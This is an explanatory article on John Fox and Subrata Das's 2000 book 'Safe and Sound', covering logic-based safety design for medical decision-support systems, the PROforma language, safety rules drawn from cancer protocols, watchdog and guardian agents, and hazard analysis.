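# "Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications" (2000), by John Fox and Subrata Das

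## The book, its authors and its central argument

*Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*, by John Fox and Subrata Das, is a book about how to build AI systems for work in which a mistake can kill someone, with medicine as its field of application. Fox and Das argue that the safety of such systems is a research problem in its own right, and they offer a method based on formal logic for addressing it. AAAI Press and MIT Press jointly published the book in the summer of 2000. It is about 325 pages long and has a foreword by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI.

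In 2000 Fox was a principal scientist at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, a British charity that is now part of Cancer Research UK, and professor of intelligent systems at University College London. He trained as an experimental psychologist and worked under Simon and Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon University before joining the Fund in 1981, according to the short biography that introduces his interview in *John Fox on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2014). At the Fund he built up a laboratory for medical AI, and one of its early products was the Oxford System of Medicine. *Recollections of John Fox* (Wyatt, 2022) describes this system as a pioneering decision aid for family doctors. Das had taken part in Fox's safety research in the 1990s and by 2000 was a principal scientist at Charles River Analytics in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

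The book has three parts, which Fox outlined in an e-mail announcing it to colleagues. Part 1 gives the medical background and introduces PROforma, the authors' formal language for clinical decisions and procedures. Part 2 discusses agents broadly, but focuses mainly on safety and hazards. An agent here is software that forms beliefs about a situation, chooses between options and carries out plans towards goals. The first two parts are informal in style. Part 3 restates the language and the agent model in mathematical logic.

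### Expert systems and the vocabulary of safety

An expert system is a program that tries to match a specialist's decisions in a narrow field by applying written knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the early 1970s, identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics, with the dose adjusted to the patient's weight. The rules could be very simple. *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (Fox and Krause, 1991) gives a typical one from a program for stomach and bowel complaints: if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then cancer is a possibility. A clinical decision support system is any software that advises health professionals on diagnosis, treatment or other decisions about a patient. Many early ones were expert systems, but the term also covers programs that use statistics.

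Such software can be safety-critical, meaning that its malfunction or misuse can cause death, injury or other serious damage. The usual examples are nuclear reactors, cars and aircraft, which are also the ones pictured in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, whether or not it does. Recommending a drug that is dangerous for a particular patient is a hazard even if the pharmacist catches it. A program is sound if it reasons correctly from the available knowledge, but a sound program can still recommend penicillin to someone whose allergy nobody has recorded. Much of the book's argument depends on this difference between soundness and safety. A formal specification uses a language with exact meaning to describe what a system should do, so that people or other programs can check the description.

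### Imitate experts, or build a theory?

The argument is about ten years older than the book. In 1990 Fox was editing *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, a journal he had founded. He introduced two papers on decision theory with an editorial, *Safe expert systems*, and in its subtitle he asked whether the way forward was to simulate experts or to build formal theories. British television had by then covered worries about expert systems, and Fox cited a 1989 report from a group under Margaret Boden when discussing calls to restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical situations. He was most alarmed by the prospect of a catastrophe whose cause nobody could establish afterwards.

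Engineers usually built expert systems to imitate specialists, by interviewing them and writing down what they knew. But psychologists had documented for decades that human judgement can be poor, especially about probabilities, and Fox pointed out that experts also forget things and become overloaded. An engineer who relies on what experts say without checking it may copy their mistakes.

The obvious formal theory was classical decision theory. In the statistician Dennis Lindley's statement of it, which Fox and Krause quote, the decision maker puts a probability on every uncertainty and a number, called a utility, on every consequence, and then takes the action with the greatest expected utility. In symbols:

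EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o of an action a, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given that action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The rational choice is the action with the largest sum.

Fox thought that anyone building expert systems should learn this theory, but that it was not enough. A likely reason is that the formula can be used only once the actions, outcomes and numbers are all in place. It gives a system no way to detect that a decision is needed, identify what kind of decision it is, choose which options to consider, or recognize that new information has made the original question the wrong one. When something happens that the designer did not foresee, a person has to step in.

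So Fox drew up his own requirements, which he grouped under performance and responsibility. For performance, he wanted a decision support system to keep making good decisions when its data are degraded, which includes judging how reliable a source is and looking for a better one. It should also work out which decision the situation calls for, since few real situations involve diagnosis alone, and revise its goals as circumstances change. For responsibility, the people who supervise the system or investigate it later must be able to find out why a decision led to an error. Where practical, a skilled supervisor must be able to overrule the system. Both sets of requirements led Fox to what he called reflection, meaning that the system and its overseers should be able to examine the options, the data, the assumptions behind them and the goal of the decision.

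A defender of decision theory could accept this whole list and reply that it describes what to build around the formula and leaves the formula itself unchanged. Fox partly agreed, since he wanted to combine statistical and knowledge-based techniques. The disagreement was over whether framing a decision is part of the theory of rational choice or only preparation for it. Fox and Krause complained that the probabilistic methods of the day needed a designer to specify the network linking options to evidence in advance, but they conceded in a footnote to their paper that other researchers were already working on that.

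Fox and Krause also objected to relying on numerical probabilities and utilities. Doctors seldom have reliable frequencies for the question at hand, and it is unclear what a subjective probability measures. Utilities are even more problematic. A drug may be painless, cheap and possible to take at home, while surgery succeeds more often but may compromise quality of life later, and it is far from clear that one scale can represent all these factors. Fox and Krause suspected that fine numerical distinctions give only an illusion of precision when data are sparse.

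They could point to some evidence that the numbers matter less than one would expect. In a study that Fox and two colleagues published in 1980, a simple Bayesian program and a set of rules without numbers each diagnosed patients from a database of about 400 people with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. Both were right about 70 per cent of the time, and the rules needed only half of the available symptom data. In a later computer simulation by T. Chard, a purely symbolic system differed from a probabilistic one only on diagnoses with a prior probability of 3 per cent or less. Fox and Krause found this encouraging, provided that a symbolic system could detect the rare conditions. That condition is important for a safety argument, because doctors might hope a computer would catch rare and serious diseases.

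Fox's answer to his own question was to do some of each. He would find out how good human decision makers reach their decisions, then improve on their methods with sound theories of logic and statistics. In a later retrospective, *The CREDO stack*, he recalled that the improvised methods of many expert systems, though successful in practice, had seemed to compare badly with "rational" mathematical models. He and his colleagues wanted to combine the flexibility of expert systems with the theoretical basis of mathematical models.

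### The RED project

Fox got the chance to work on safety directly in the early 1990s, when he set up a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). He told Muehlhauser that it aimed to produce a general design for autonomous agents that would be at least as competent as people doing comparable tasks, and hence at least as trustworthy. The project used medicine as its test case.

RED was a three-year, £1.3 million project funded by a British government programme on safety-critical systems. Tech Monitor reported about a year in that the Imperial Cancer Research Fund was to build an application for managing cancer patients, and Lloyd's Register one for assessing the safety of installations such as ships and nuclear power stations. Researchers at Queen Mary and Westfield College in London studied how to represent general safety concepts, such as "fail-safe", inside a decision support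 system. Integral Solutions, an expert-systems firm, hoped to license the resulting tools. Masons, a law firm, looked into who should be sued if things went wrong.

The RED project's most useful idea for the book is the distinction between intrinsic safety and what Fox, Hammond and colleagues, including Das, call consequential safety in *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (1994). Intrinsic safety is the familiar task of making sure that the knowledge base and the programs that use it are free of errors. Consequential safety concerns a problem that remains even when they are. Medical knowledge is incomplete and often uncertain, and its limits may be poorly understood, so a system with no demonstrable fault can still give unsafe advice. The RED team responded by looking for general rules of safety reasoning, formalising a decision procedure that could apply those rules explicitly,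 and adapting formal specification and verification from software engineering to knowledge bases.

### The argument, and who disputed it in 2000

Fox and Das argue that AI will enter settings where small faults can be catastrophic, and that correct reasoning alone will not make it safe there. They conclude that safety needs its own design effort, and that logic gives engineers a foundation for some guarantees.

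In 1990 Fox had thought it beyond doubt that AI would enter such settings, and the publisher's description of *Safe and Sound* treats this as already happening in medicine. An exchange at the end of September 2000, a few months after the book appeared, supports this. It took place on a University of York mailing list used by safety engineers, and dealt with intelligent systems in general and automated cars especially. Ken Frith, a consultant, wrote that several clients wanted to put machine intelligence, from knowledge-based systems to neural networks, into safety-related products. His firm's stock answer for safety-critical functions was "you don't", but this was getting harder to enforce because customers were pleading for usefulness to come before safety, and he feared that they would go ahead regardless.

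Nobody in that position doubts that AI is coming, but there was a dispute over whether a responsible engineer should help introduce it. *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, a report Harper wrote in reply to the exchange in October 2000, collected the list's advice for anyone facing the problem immediately. The engineer should first try to redesign the system without the AI. If the customer refuses, the engineer should isolate the AI behind conventional components that can block it, or withdraw from the project if that is impossible. Peter Ladkin, another contributor, added that professional codes of practice oblige an engineer to tell a client when a request is beyond the state of the art. Fox and Das proposed to advance the state of the art instead, though a doctor who can reject the computer's advice already acts somewhat like one of Harper's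 conventional components.

The two camps agreed that a system can reason correctly and still be unsafe. Fox and Thomson (2003) write in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* that a medical system working exactly as intended may overlook an unusual combination of illnesses or a local shortage of resources. Harper's example was the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. Its brakes and spoilers were designed to wait until the aircraft's weight had settled on its wheels, because uneven braking at speed can throw an aircraft off the side of the runway. Air traffic control had given the pilots wrong information about the wind, the aircraft came in too fast, and lift from the wings kept the weight off the wheels until too little runway remained. Harper thought the braking system made the right decision throughout. His account draws on web material and remembered press reports,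 so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about the accident.

Fox and Das argue that correctness is not enough and that safety must also be designed in. According to the jacket text, they insist that guaranteeing safety deserves as much intelligence, human and artificial, as getting the task done. Safety engineers would hardly have objected, but developers of clinical software needed persuading. Fox and Thomson observed that these developers had so far cared more about whether their systems worked than whether they were safe.

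Those developers also could not just adopt the rules of an older industry. Harper criticised the aviation standard that a catastrophic system failure should have a probability below one in a billion per flying hour. The figure was derived from a rate of roughly one fatal accident per million hours, with a tenth of these attributed to system failures and the result divided among about a hundred possible failures: (10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹. The calculation leaves out human error because it assumes that a pilot handles all interaction between the aircraft and the outside world. That assumption fails once software makes some of the pilot's decisions, and Harper thought it an open question whether anyone could ever claim such a low failure rate for those decisions.

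Fox and Das chose logic programming, in which a program consists of logical statements and the computer draws conclusions from them. In his 2001 announcement, *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox explained that they worked in a cancer institute and their programs were for use with real patients, so they wanted design tools with a formal foundation strong enough to give "some guarantees of quality and integrity". Lucas had also argued, in *Logic engineering in medicine* (1995), that safety-critical medical software needs a solid foundation and that logic supplies one, with its precise notions of consistency and soundness. But most of the software industry had not taken up logic programming, and neither had medical informatics. Fox admitted that this surprised and disappointed him, and suggested that its academic advocates had spent too long on elegance and too little on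 practical engineering.

Harper's more basic objection was that formal methods help developers define a system but not decide which system to define. If a specification is already known to be satisfactory, an engineer can use these methods to derive a program that meets it without error. But the methods alone cannot show that the specified behaviour is safe, because a proof takes the statement of required behaviour as an axiom. Ladkin saw no method of verifying intelligence that came close to verification in ordinary formal work.

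Some of the list's worries do not apply to Fox and Das's book. Frith worried mainly about systems that keep changing as they learn, because tests of one version are weak evidence about the next, whereas a hand-written rule base changes only when somebody edits it. Harper also granted that symbolic reasoning had succeeded in narrow advisory and diagnostic tasks, like those in the book. But it had done badly in robots that had to cope with ordinary, changing surroundings. That counts against extending the method to other hazardous settings, which the publisher's description proposes.

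The objection about axioms does apply to them, and Fox in effect conceded it. He and Thomson wrote in 2003 that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base clinically complete or objectively correct, since it can only capture the current state of professional opinion. A developer can formally verify only that it meets certain technical requirements, such as consistency.

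## Specifying clinical decisions in a formal language

Fox and Das wanted to describe clinical decisions in a way that doctors would recognise and a computer could carry out exactly. They describe the reasoning with the "domino" model, which sets out how an agent gets from noticing a situation to acting on it. PROforma, a language for writing clinical software, implements most of that model.

### From beliefs to actions

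Das, Fox and two colleagues set out the model in a 1997 journal article. Its six nodes represent an agent's beliefs, goals, candidate options, commitments, plans and actions, and the arrows between them represent the reasoning that leads from one to another. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) explains the model using the example of a patient, Joan Smith, who is losing weight rapidly for no obvious reason.

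The agent starts with the belief that the patient is losing weight. From this belief and general medical knowledge, it forms the goal of finding the cause. To meet that goal, it identifies candidate explanations, here the physical and psychological conditions that could cause the weight loss. It then constructs arguments for and against each candidate, asking questions or ordering tests where it needs more information. Once one explanation is convincing enough, the agent commits to it.

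Suppose the diagnosis is a gastric ulcer. This new belief raises a new goal, to choose the best treatment. The agent repeats the process with treatments as the candidates and arguments about effectiveness, side effects, cost and interactions with other drugs. This time it commits to a plan, which may be a single prescription or many steps of care. Carrying out the plan produces new observations, which may lead the agent to change the plan or even reverse the diagnosis.

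In the formal version, each arrow is a separate logic with its own rules of inference. The most important is the logic of argument. Doctors often have good reasons both for and against a claim. Classical logic is poorly suited to this, because a proof settles a question and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In Fox's summary, an argument consists of a claim, the grounds for it and a qualifier. For Joan Smith, the claim might be that she has an ulcer, the grounds that she has pain after meals and that ulcers cause such pain, and the qualifier "supports". The qualifier can also be a number. Arguments for and against the same claim can coexist, and the agent weighs them afterwards.

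In the 2013 account, an agent should stop weighing its options and commit to one once further information would not change its preference, or once getting that information would be worse than making a wrong decision. This standard is hard to meet because the agent has to estimate the value of information it does not yet have.

### Tasks and templates

In *The PROforma guideline specification language*, Bury, Fox and Sutton point out that separate if-then rules have a weakness because the right response to a condition depends on where it occurs. The same fact about a patient could be evidence for a diagnosis, a requirement for starting a treatment or a reason to avoid a drug. PROforma therefore places rules inside tasks.

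Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996) describe four classes of task in *PROforma*. A plan is a set of subtasks, usually in a particular order, that together serve a clinical objective. A decision is a choice between options. An action is a procedure outside the computer, such as giving an injection. An enquiry obtains information, for example from a laboratory database.

Writing an application takes two steps. The designer first draws the tasks as a network, usually working from a published guideline, with arrows showing which tasks must wait for others. One of the 1996 examples, a French protocol for limited breast cancer, begins with a decision between mastectomy and conservative treatment. Conservative treatment is itself a plan that contains surgery, a re-evaluation, radiotherapy and a later decision between hormonal therapy and six cycles of chemotherapy. Specialists can read such a drawing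 without knowing how to program.

The second step is to fill in a template for each task, so that a computer can run the network. Some entries, such as the clinical goal, are common to all tasks, and others are specific to one class of task. A decision has five entries of its own: the candidates, the arguments, the commitment rules, the sources of information, and the mandatory information, without which the decision cannot be made.

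The language covers less than the model does. Fox and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that PROforma software could only retrieve options from a knowledge base, and that the language had no support for learning and no special support for monitoring. Fox's complaint that decision theory does not determine which options to consider therefore applies in part to PROforma too, because someone still has to list the options.

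### A decision about acute asthma

An early PROforma application follows a British Thoracic Society guideline on treating adults with acute asthma in emergency departments. Its first task is to decide whether the attack is mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening, and each answer leads to a different branch of treatment. Staff enter the patient's peak flow (the fastest rate at which the patient can blow air out) and related information. Meanwhile, two "watchdog" decisions check the record for hazards.

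The following example shows how a designer might fill in the template for the first decision. The patient, thresholds and arguments are fictional and are not medical guidance.

| Attribute | Entry in the fictional example |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Mild, moderate, severe, life-threatening |
| Arguments | Rules such as "peak flow at or below half of the patient's best supports severe" |
| Commitment rule | Recommend a candidate if its net support is at least 1 and higher than that of every other candidate |
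| Sources | Peak flow, breathing rate, pulse, speech, alertness, blood oxygen |
| Mandatory information | Peak flow, breathing rate |

A woman arrives with a peak flow of 45 per cent of her best. She is taking 28 breaths a minute and her pulse is 105. She is alert and can speak in full sentences, but nobody has measured her blood oxygen yet. According to Asthma + Lung UK's *Completing an asthma action plan with your patients*, peak flow does not always change when symptoms get worse, so several kinds of evidence are useful here.

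The simplest way to combine arguments into a candidate's net support is to weight them equally and subtract the number against the candidate from the number for it. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool call this the Bentham rule.

| Candidate | Arguments for | Arguments against | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Full sentences | Low peak flow, fast breathing | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Moderate | Full sentences, pulse below 110 | Low peak flow, fast breathing | 2 − 2 = 0 |
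| Severe | Low peak flow, fast breathing | Full sentences | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Life-threatening | None | Full sentences, alert | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Only "severe" satisfies the commitment rule, so the program recommends it and lists the reasons. A doctor can then accept or reject the recommendation. A designer can also configure a PROforma system to commit automatically.

Suppose the oxygen reading then comes back dangerously low. If the designer has made this one more argument for "life-threatening", that candidate rises from −2 to −1. "Severe" is still at 1, so the program still recommends it. Because all arguments count equally, two reassuring signs outweigh one that should be decisive.

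The designer could fix this by raising the weight of the oxygen argument to at least 4, in whole numbers, since a weight of 3 would only produce a tie (3 − 2 = 1). Alternatively, a special commitment rule could make the low reading sufficient by itself. Either change makes the original recommendation look premature, because the missing oxygen reading could now reverse it once obtained. By the 2013 standard, the program should wait for the reading unless the delay would be more dangerous than a mistake.

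### Arguments or probabilities?

*PROforma guidelines and care pathways*, by Fox, Patkar and colleagues (2006), names the use of logical arguments in place of traditional decision analysis as one of the features that set PROforma apart from rival languages. The oxygen example shows why a statistician might object. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, already provides weights. If the findings are independent of one another once the diagnosis is fixed, it can be written as a sum:

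log(odds after the findings) = log(odds before) + Σ log(likelihood ratio of each finding)

The odds of a diagnosis are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A finding's likelihood ratio is its probability in patients with the condition divided by its probability in patients without the condition. A sign that hardly ever occurs outside life-threatening attacks has a very large ratio, so it counts heavily without any special rule.

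Seen this way, the Bentham rule is Bayes' theorem without the starting odds and with every finding given the same strength. Leaving out the starting odds matters most for rare conditions, which may be why symbolic and probabilistic systems differed on them in Chard's simulation. The rule also exaggerates the evidence when it counts overlapping findings as separate arguments. Low peak flow and fast breathing, for example, may both result from the same narrowed airways. The simple sum above has the same fault, but a fuller probabilistic model can represent the overlap.

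A simulation in the 2013 paper, described there as not medically realistic, raises a similar question. An agent has to choose between aspirin and clopidogrel for an elderly woman with a suspected heart attack. It treats both drugs as easily available and effective against pain and clotting, but aspirin is also cheap, so it provisionally prefers aspirin. A second agent, which specialises in drug safety, then finds that the woman has gastritis, which aspirin makes worse. The first agent adds this argument against aspirin and switches to clopidogrel. But if each stated reason counts as one, the drugs should now be tied, with three net arguments each. The switch must depend on a weight or detail that the published description leaves out.

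The best case for arguments starts from Fox and Krause's complaint that the numbers a probabilistic method needs are often missing. Bury and colleagues make the same complaint, though they accept that the probabilistic theory is sound. Arguments also let a system reason about its own reasons. If one reason favours treatment A, another favours B, and a third casts doubt on the reason for A, then B is preferable, other things being equal. The system can reach this conclusion without numbers, and a doctor who disagrees can see which reason to dispute.

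Fox also doubted that utilities could replace goals. *Modelling Clinical Goals*, by Fox, Alabassi and colleagues, discusses a proposal to treat a goal as a state with positive utility. They doubt that one number could capture an instruction such as keeping blood sugar within safe limits for several hours before starting a treatment. Utilities can apply to whole sequences of events, including how long the blood sugar stayed safe, but somebody would still have to specify them.

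The two approaches are compatible. Fox treats Bayesian methods as a special form of argumentation, and PROforma accepts numerical weights. A designer can also build an argument system whose choices satisfy the classical theory, as *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (2019) sets out to do. But a framework that accepts almost any way of combining reasons cannot guarantee that a particular way is a good one. Designers should use reliable frequencies where they exist. Arguments have the greatest advantage in the many clinical decisions that lack such frequencies, but even there somebody has to check that the important arguments are given enough weight.

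### What a formal language can check

*The syntax and semantics of the PROforma guideline modeling language* (Sutton and Fox, 2003) gives PROforma an operational semantics, which defines the language by exact rules for how a program's state changes at each step. The paper defines how tasks run, how to evaluate the expressions that query a task's state, and which operations outside software may perform on a running application, such as changing a data value or making a decision.

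With these rules, anyone who has the specification, the data and the sequence of operations can work out what the program should do next. For example, if a nurse corrects a peak flow reading, the rules determine which arguments still hold. They also give different programs a common standard for running the same guideline, although according to the 2013 paper, the programs implement some details differently.

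Bury and colleagues list automatic consistency checking as one of the original requirements for the language. In the asthma example, a checking tool could look for an argument that uses a reading no enquiry collects, or for two tasks that each wait for the other to finish. It could also search for combinations of readings for which no candidate satisfies the commitment rule, so that the program recommends nothing.

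None of these checks would catch the oxygen mistake, because the faulty version contains no contradiction and runs exactly as its designer wrote it. The error is the medical judgement that a dangerously low reading deserves no more weight than the ability to speak in full sentences, and only someone who knows about asthma could find it. Harper's objection about axioms also applies to the guideline.

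A clinical model can run without being correct, as one built for COVID-19 care in 2020 shows. In *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge*, Fox, Khan and colleagues (2020) describe turning guidance published that March into a PROforma application in about three weeks. The application, online by early April, had 46 data definitions and eight main decisions. Its developers said that it was incomplete and that qualified clinicians needed to improve and validate it. Comments from clinicians and newer guidance soon led them to replace a single decision about escalating care with three different ones in the pathway for family doctors.

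### Reading the specification, and recovering from failure

If only clinicians can find such errors, they have to be able to read the specification. Sutton, Taylor and Earle tested this while building a web-based system for people with high blood pressure, and reported the results in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (2006). Pharmacists at six community pharmacies were to measure patients' blood pressure, and the system would advise whether a patient should return in two, four or eight weeks, change medication or see a doctor urgently. The evaluation relies mainly on notes Sutton kept as the developer and discussed with the other two. He had also co-written PROforma's semantics, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

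PROforma could express the medical reasoning, and its arguments generally worked well as explanations for users. Its diagrams were less satisfactory because the language had no standard way to draw arguments or conditions. A diagram could show that the system might tell a patient to return in two weeks, but not under what circumstances. The team therefore discussed the guideline using UML activity diagrams, a general-purpose notation from software engineering, and then translated these into PROforma. The translation could introduce errors, and it also made good explanations harder to produce.

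Sutton and colleagues found other problems that affect safety. A PROforma argument belongs to only one candidate, so a reason for one option and against another has to appear twice. In the asthma example, "full sentences" appears four times, and a designer who revised the rule could easily miss a copy. The pharmacy software also assumed that only one of the possible actions would be active at a time, but PROforma could not express or enforce that condition.

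PROforma also gave designers no way to hide a guideline's internal details from the rest of the software. Replacing the three "return" actions with one that has a variable number of weeks would leave the medical logic unchanged, but it could break another component that relied on all three. *Requirements for guidelines systems*, a later review of the software engineering involved, describes modularity and information hiding as neglected in guideline languages generally.

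The handling of goals was a more basic weakness. Goals have their own node in the domino model, but *Modelling Clinical Goals* reports that the formal semantics still left them out and that existing software handled them unsatisfactorily. In Arezzo, the commercial version, a goal was a verb and an object, such as "manage: hypertension". Arezzo stopped a task once its goal became true and skipped the task if the goal was already true. In Tallis, the research version, a goal was only a text description.

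This matters because a plan can be completed without achieving its purpose. A patient can take every dose of a drug and still have high blood pressure. Fox and colleagues admitted that Arezzo's treatment of goals did not cover how a system should recover from such a failure, and they sketched a remedy. The software would search a library for another task with the same goal, then check that the patient's condition did not rule it out and that its consequences would not conflict with the rest of the plan. At the time, a person still had to assemble the replacement by hand in Tallis.

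## Finding hazards and managing them while the system runs

The faulty asthma program described earlier would pass every formal check and still understate an emergency. Computer scientists outside medicine also knew about this problem. In *Critical System Properties*, Rushby (1993) noted that a computer's failure can have serious consequences, and so can its correct operation if it was built to flawed requirements. Fox's group responded by treating safety as a separate body of knowledge. Besides knowledge of how to treat a disease, a system would have general rules for avoiding harm and would apply them while it ran.

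### Safety rules from cancer protocols

The group found these rules by studying cancer trials. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, by Hammond, Harris and colleagues, describes a safety review that the RED team carried out before building OaSiS, a program to help doctors follow protocols, the detailed treatment plans for trials. One clinic might use as many as 40 protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. Mistakes are dangerous because the dose of chemotherapy that works best against a tumour is usually close to one that threatens the patient's life.

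The team analysed many protocols, talked to clinical and pharmacy staff, and looked for reasoning that recurred. They wrote this reasoning as general rules with blanks for the actions, the effect and the plan. The 1994 paper explains four of these rules in detail.

| Rule | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | A necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, and another action that fits the plan helps avoid it | Give fluids before chemotherapy that causes vomiting |
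| Warn | Carrying out a necessary action wrongly could have a hazardous effect | Infuse piroxantrone slowly, because of the risk of seizures |
| Do not aggravate | An action would worsen a hazardous effect of necessary treatment, and has an alternative that would not | Avoid gentamicin with cisplatin |
| Do not reduce efficacy | An action would weaken necessary treatment, and is unnecessary or has an alternative | Avoid aspirin with interferon; indomethacin does not weaken it |

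The last rule counts as a safety rule because weaker treatment of a cancer is itself hazardous.

Suppose that a patient receiving cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys, develops an infection. The doctor wants to add the antibiotic gentamicin. The "do not aggravate" rule has five conditions, and the program checks each of them:

1. Cisplatin is a necessary part of the plan. The trial protocol requires it.
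2. Cisplatin produces an effect, in this case kidney damage.
3. That effect is potentially hazardous.
4. Gentamicin makes the effect worse or more likely, because it is also toxic to the kidneys.
5. Gentamicin has an alternative without that effect. Assume that another antibiotic would treat this infection and spare the kidneys.

All five conditions hold, so the program advises against gentamicin and the doctor can prescribe the other antibiotic. If the bacteria resisted every other drug, the fifth condition would fail and the rule would not apply. That is reasonable, since an untreated infection could kill the patient, but the doctor would get no warning from this rule when the kidneys most need watching. The "prevent" rule might cover this case if the program has information about a protective measure.

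Unlike the efficacy rule, the aggravation rule does not block an action merely because it is unnecessary. Read literally, it would allow an unneeded drug that harms the kidneys and has no substitute, unless the designer counts doing nothing as an alternative.

The rules contain no drug names, which is their main advantage over a list of forbidden pairs. If pharmacists add a new antibiotic to the knowledge base and record that it is toxic to the kidneys, the rule covers it immediately. A European project from 1996 was meant to build on this. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the plan was to use the RED team's "safety axioms" to deal with unforeseeable hazards, combine them with the domino model and apply the result to cancer protocols. "Unforeseeable" is too strong, because the rules can find a combination that nobody foresaw only if somebody has already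 recorded what each drug does.

In OaSiS, the rules against aggravation and reduced efficacy checked the doctor's decisions more than the computer's. The program proposed a treatment, and the rules vetted any changes the doctor made. The "prevent" rule could also generate text for new protocols, though Hammond and colleagues worried that highly trained clinicians might find this patronising.

Some instructions fitted none of the rules. One protocol included a warning not to treat a high level of bilirubin, a substance that the liver clears from the blood, as a reason to reduce the dose of etoposide. The warning excludes one reason for reducing the dose, but the doctor may still reduce it for others. The team had not yet worked out how to represent such an instruction.

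### From constraints to a logic of safety

The team first wrote the rules in an extended form of Horn clauses, the if-then statements used in logic programming. They coded the aggravation and efficacy rules as integrity constraints, conditions that a database must satisfy after every change. Here, the database held the treatment decisions that the doctor had worked out with the program. Adding gentamicin to a plan with cisplatin would violate a constraint, so the doctor would need to choose something safer.

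This approach had no good way to represent time. Doctors should avoid gentamicin during cisplatin treatment and immediately afterwards, but the general rule covers only the period during treatment. The order of treatments can also matter. Doctors always give taxol before cisplatin because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells. A constraint based only on which drugs are in the plan would either accept both orders or reject both.

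Integrity constraints also could not express obligation or permission. Protocols often specify what staff must do, what they may do and what needs authorisation, but a constraint can only accept or reject a change.

Hammond and colleagues therefore experimented with a modal logic, which adds operators to ordinary statements to qualify them. It drew on a logic for reasoning about safety that Das and Fox had presented at a conference in Granada in 1993. In simplified notation, the main operators are:

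| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SAFE(a) | Doing a counts as safe |
| AUTH(a) | Staff have permission to do a |
| PREF(a, b) | Doing a is a better choice than doing b |
| OBLG(f) | Staff must do f, or must make sure that f holds |

Another operator marks an action as one the system can recommend, and another attaches a time interval to a statement. With these operators, a designer could record that the patient receives cisplatin from Monday to Wednesday, that gentamicin is unsafe until some days later, that another antibiotic is preferred, and that treating the infection is obligatory. The logic also separates safety from authority. If no other antibiotic works, a consultant might authorise gentamicin even though it is unsafe, and the program could represent both facts without contradiction.

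These operators get their meaning from "possible worlds". The patient's present state is one world, and each action leads to another. This suits a patient whose condition keeps changing, whereas Hammond and colleagues point out that classical logic has no proper account of updates. However, the extra expressiveness limits the use of standard inference methods. A program can translate statements about time, safety, recommendation and authorisation into ordinary first-order logic and apply those methods, but in general it cannot do this for obligation and preference.

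The logic also does not define safety. Somebody has to supply the rules for what counts as safe before a program can use SAFE(a) to reason about safe actions. In *Safety Logics*, Bell and Huang (1998) tried to analyse the concept of safety, starting with absolute safety. But Fox told Muehlhauser in 2014 that it was still unclear what "safe" meant in computational terms.

Talking to specialists was at least as important to the practical work as the notation. *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994), the RED team's journal article on the same work, recommends combining informal and formal analysis, based on a detailed study of the field with oncologists and pharmacists. The rules came from the informal study, and formalizing them made them exact and revealed gaps.

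### Watchdogs and guardians

A constraint applies when somebody changes the plan, but a patient can also get worse while the plan stays the same. To catch this, Fox and colleagues put watchdogs in their asthma application that keep checking the record while the rest of the guideline runs.

A watchdog could have limited the damage in the fictional asthma example. The designer could set it to raise an alarm at any dangerously low oxygen reading, regardless of how the main decision weighed its arguments. The weighting mistake would remain, but the alarm could still alert staff to the danger.

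A guardian monitors how people use the decision system as well as the patient's condition. Fox and Thomson propose a milder kind that flags unusual or possibly harmful events, and a stronger kind that intervenes when a decision looks inappropriate or nobody has acted on a hazard.

Modgil and Fox, in *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, give this job to a separate agent, which constructs arguments about whether an action is safe and discusses them with the agents that plan the treatment. In the simulation, a drug-safety agent objected to aspirin for a woman with gastritis. The arrangement is appealing because the planning agent did not need to know everything about drug safety and could respond to the objection by choosing another drug instead of stopping.

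### From hazard search to safety case

Designers have to decide what a watchdog should watch for and how much safety work an application needs. In *A quality and safety framework for point-of-care clinical guidelines*, Fox and Bury (2000) compared PROforma with two other languages for computerised guidelines, Arden Syntax and GLIF, against a set of quality and safety requirements. They found different strengths in each and proposed a framework that combined documentation standards from medical publishing, rigorous design methods from software engineering and active safety management from AI.

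Fox and Thomson later proposed a more detailed process that starts with a limited hazard and operability study (HAZOP) at the beginning of development. In a HAZOP, engineers usually go through a design piece by piece and ask what would happen if each part deviated from its purpose. In the asthma example, they might ask what happens if the oxygen reading is missing, late, wrong or from another patient. The answers determine which of four risk levels applies to the application. Fox and Thomson offered these levels as a basis for discussion.

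| Risk level | What the HAZOP finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system's advice could cause significant, avoidable hazards, such as a drug that is dangerous for this patient |
| 2 | The advice should cause no hazards, but the system might neglect a situation that needs treatment, such as an existing illness |
| 3 | The system should neither cause nor miss a hazard, but might fail to anticipate a later problem, for example by not telling other staff what has been done |
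| 4 | Neither use nor misuse has identifiable consequences for illness or death |

These levels rank systems by how they can contribute to harm, not by how severe or likely that harm is. A program that overlooks a fatal disease could therefore rank below one that recommends a drug with significant but survivable side effects. This is a weakness in a scheme meant to match effort to risk, although systems at any of the first three levels need extra safety work.

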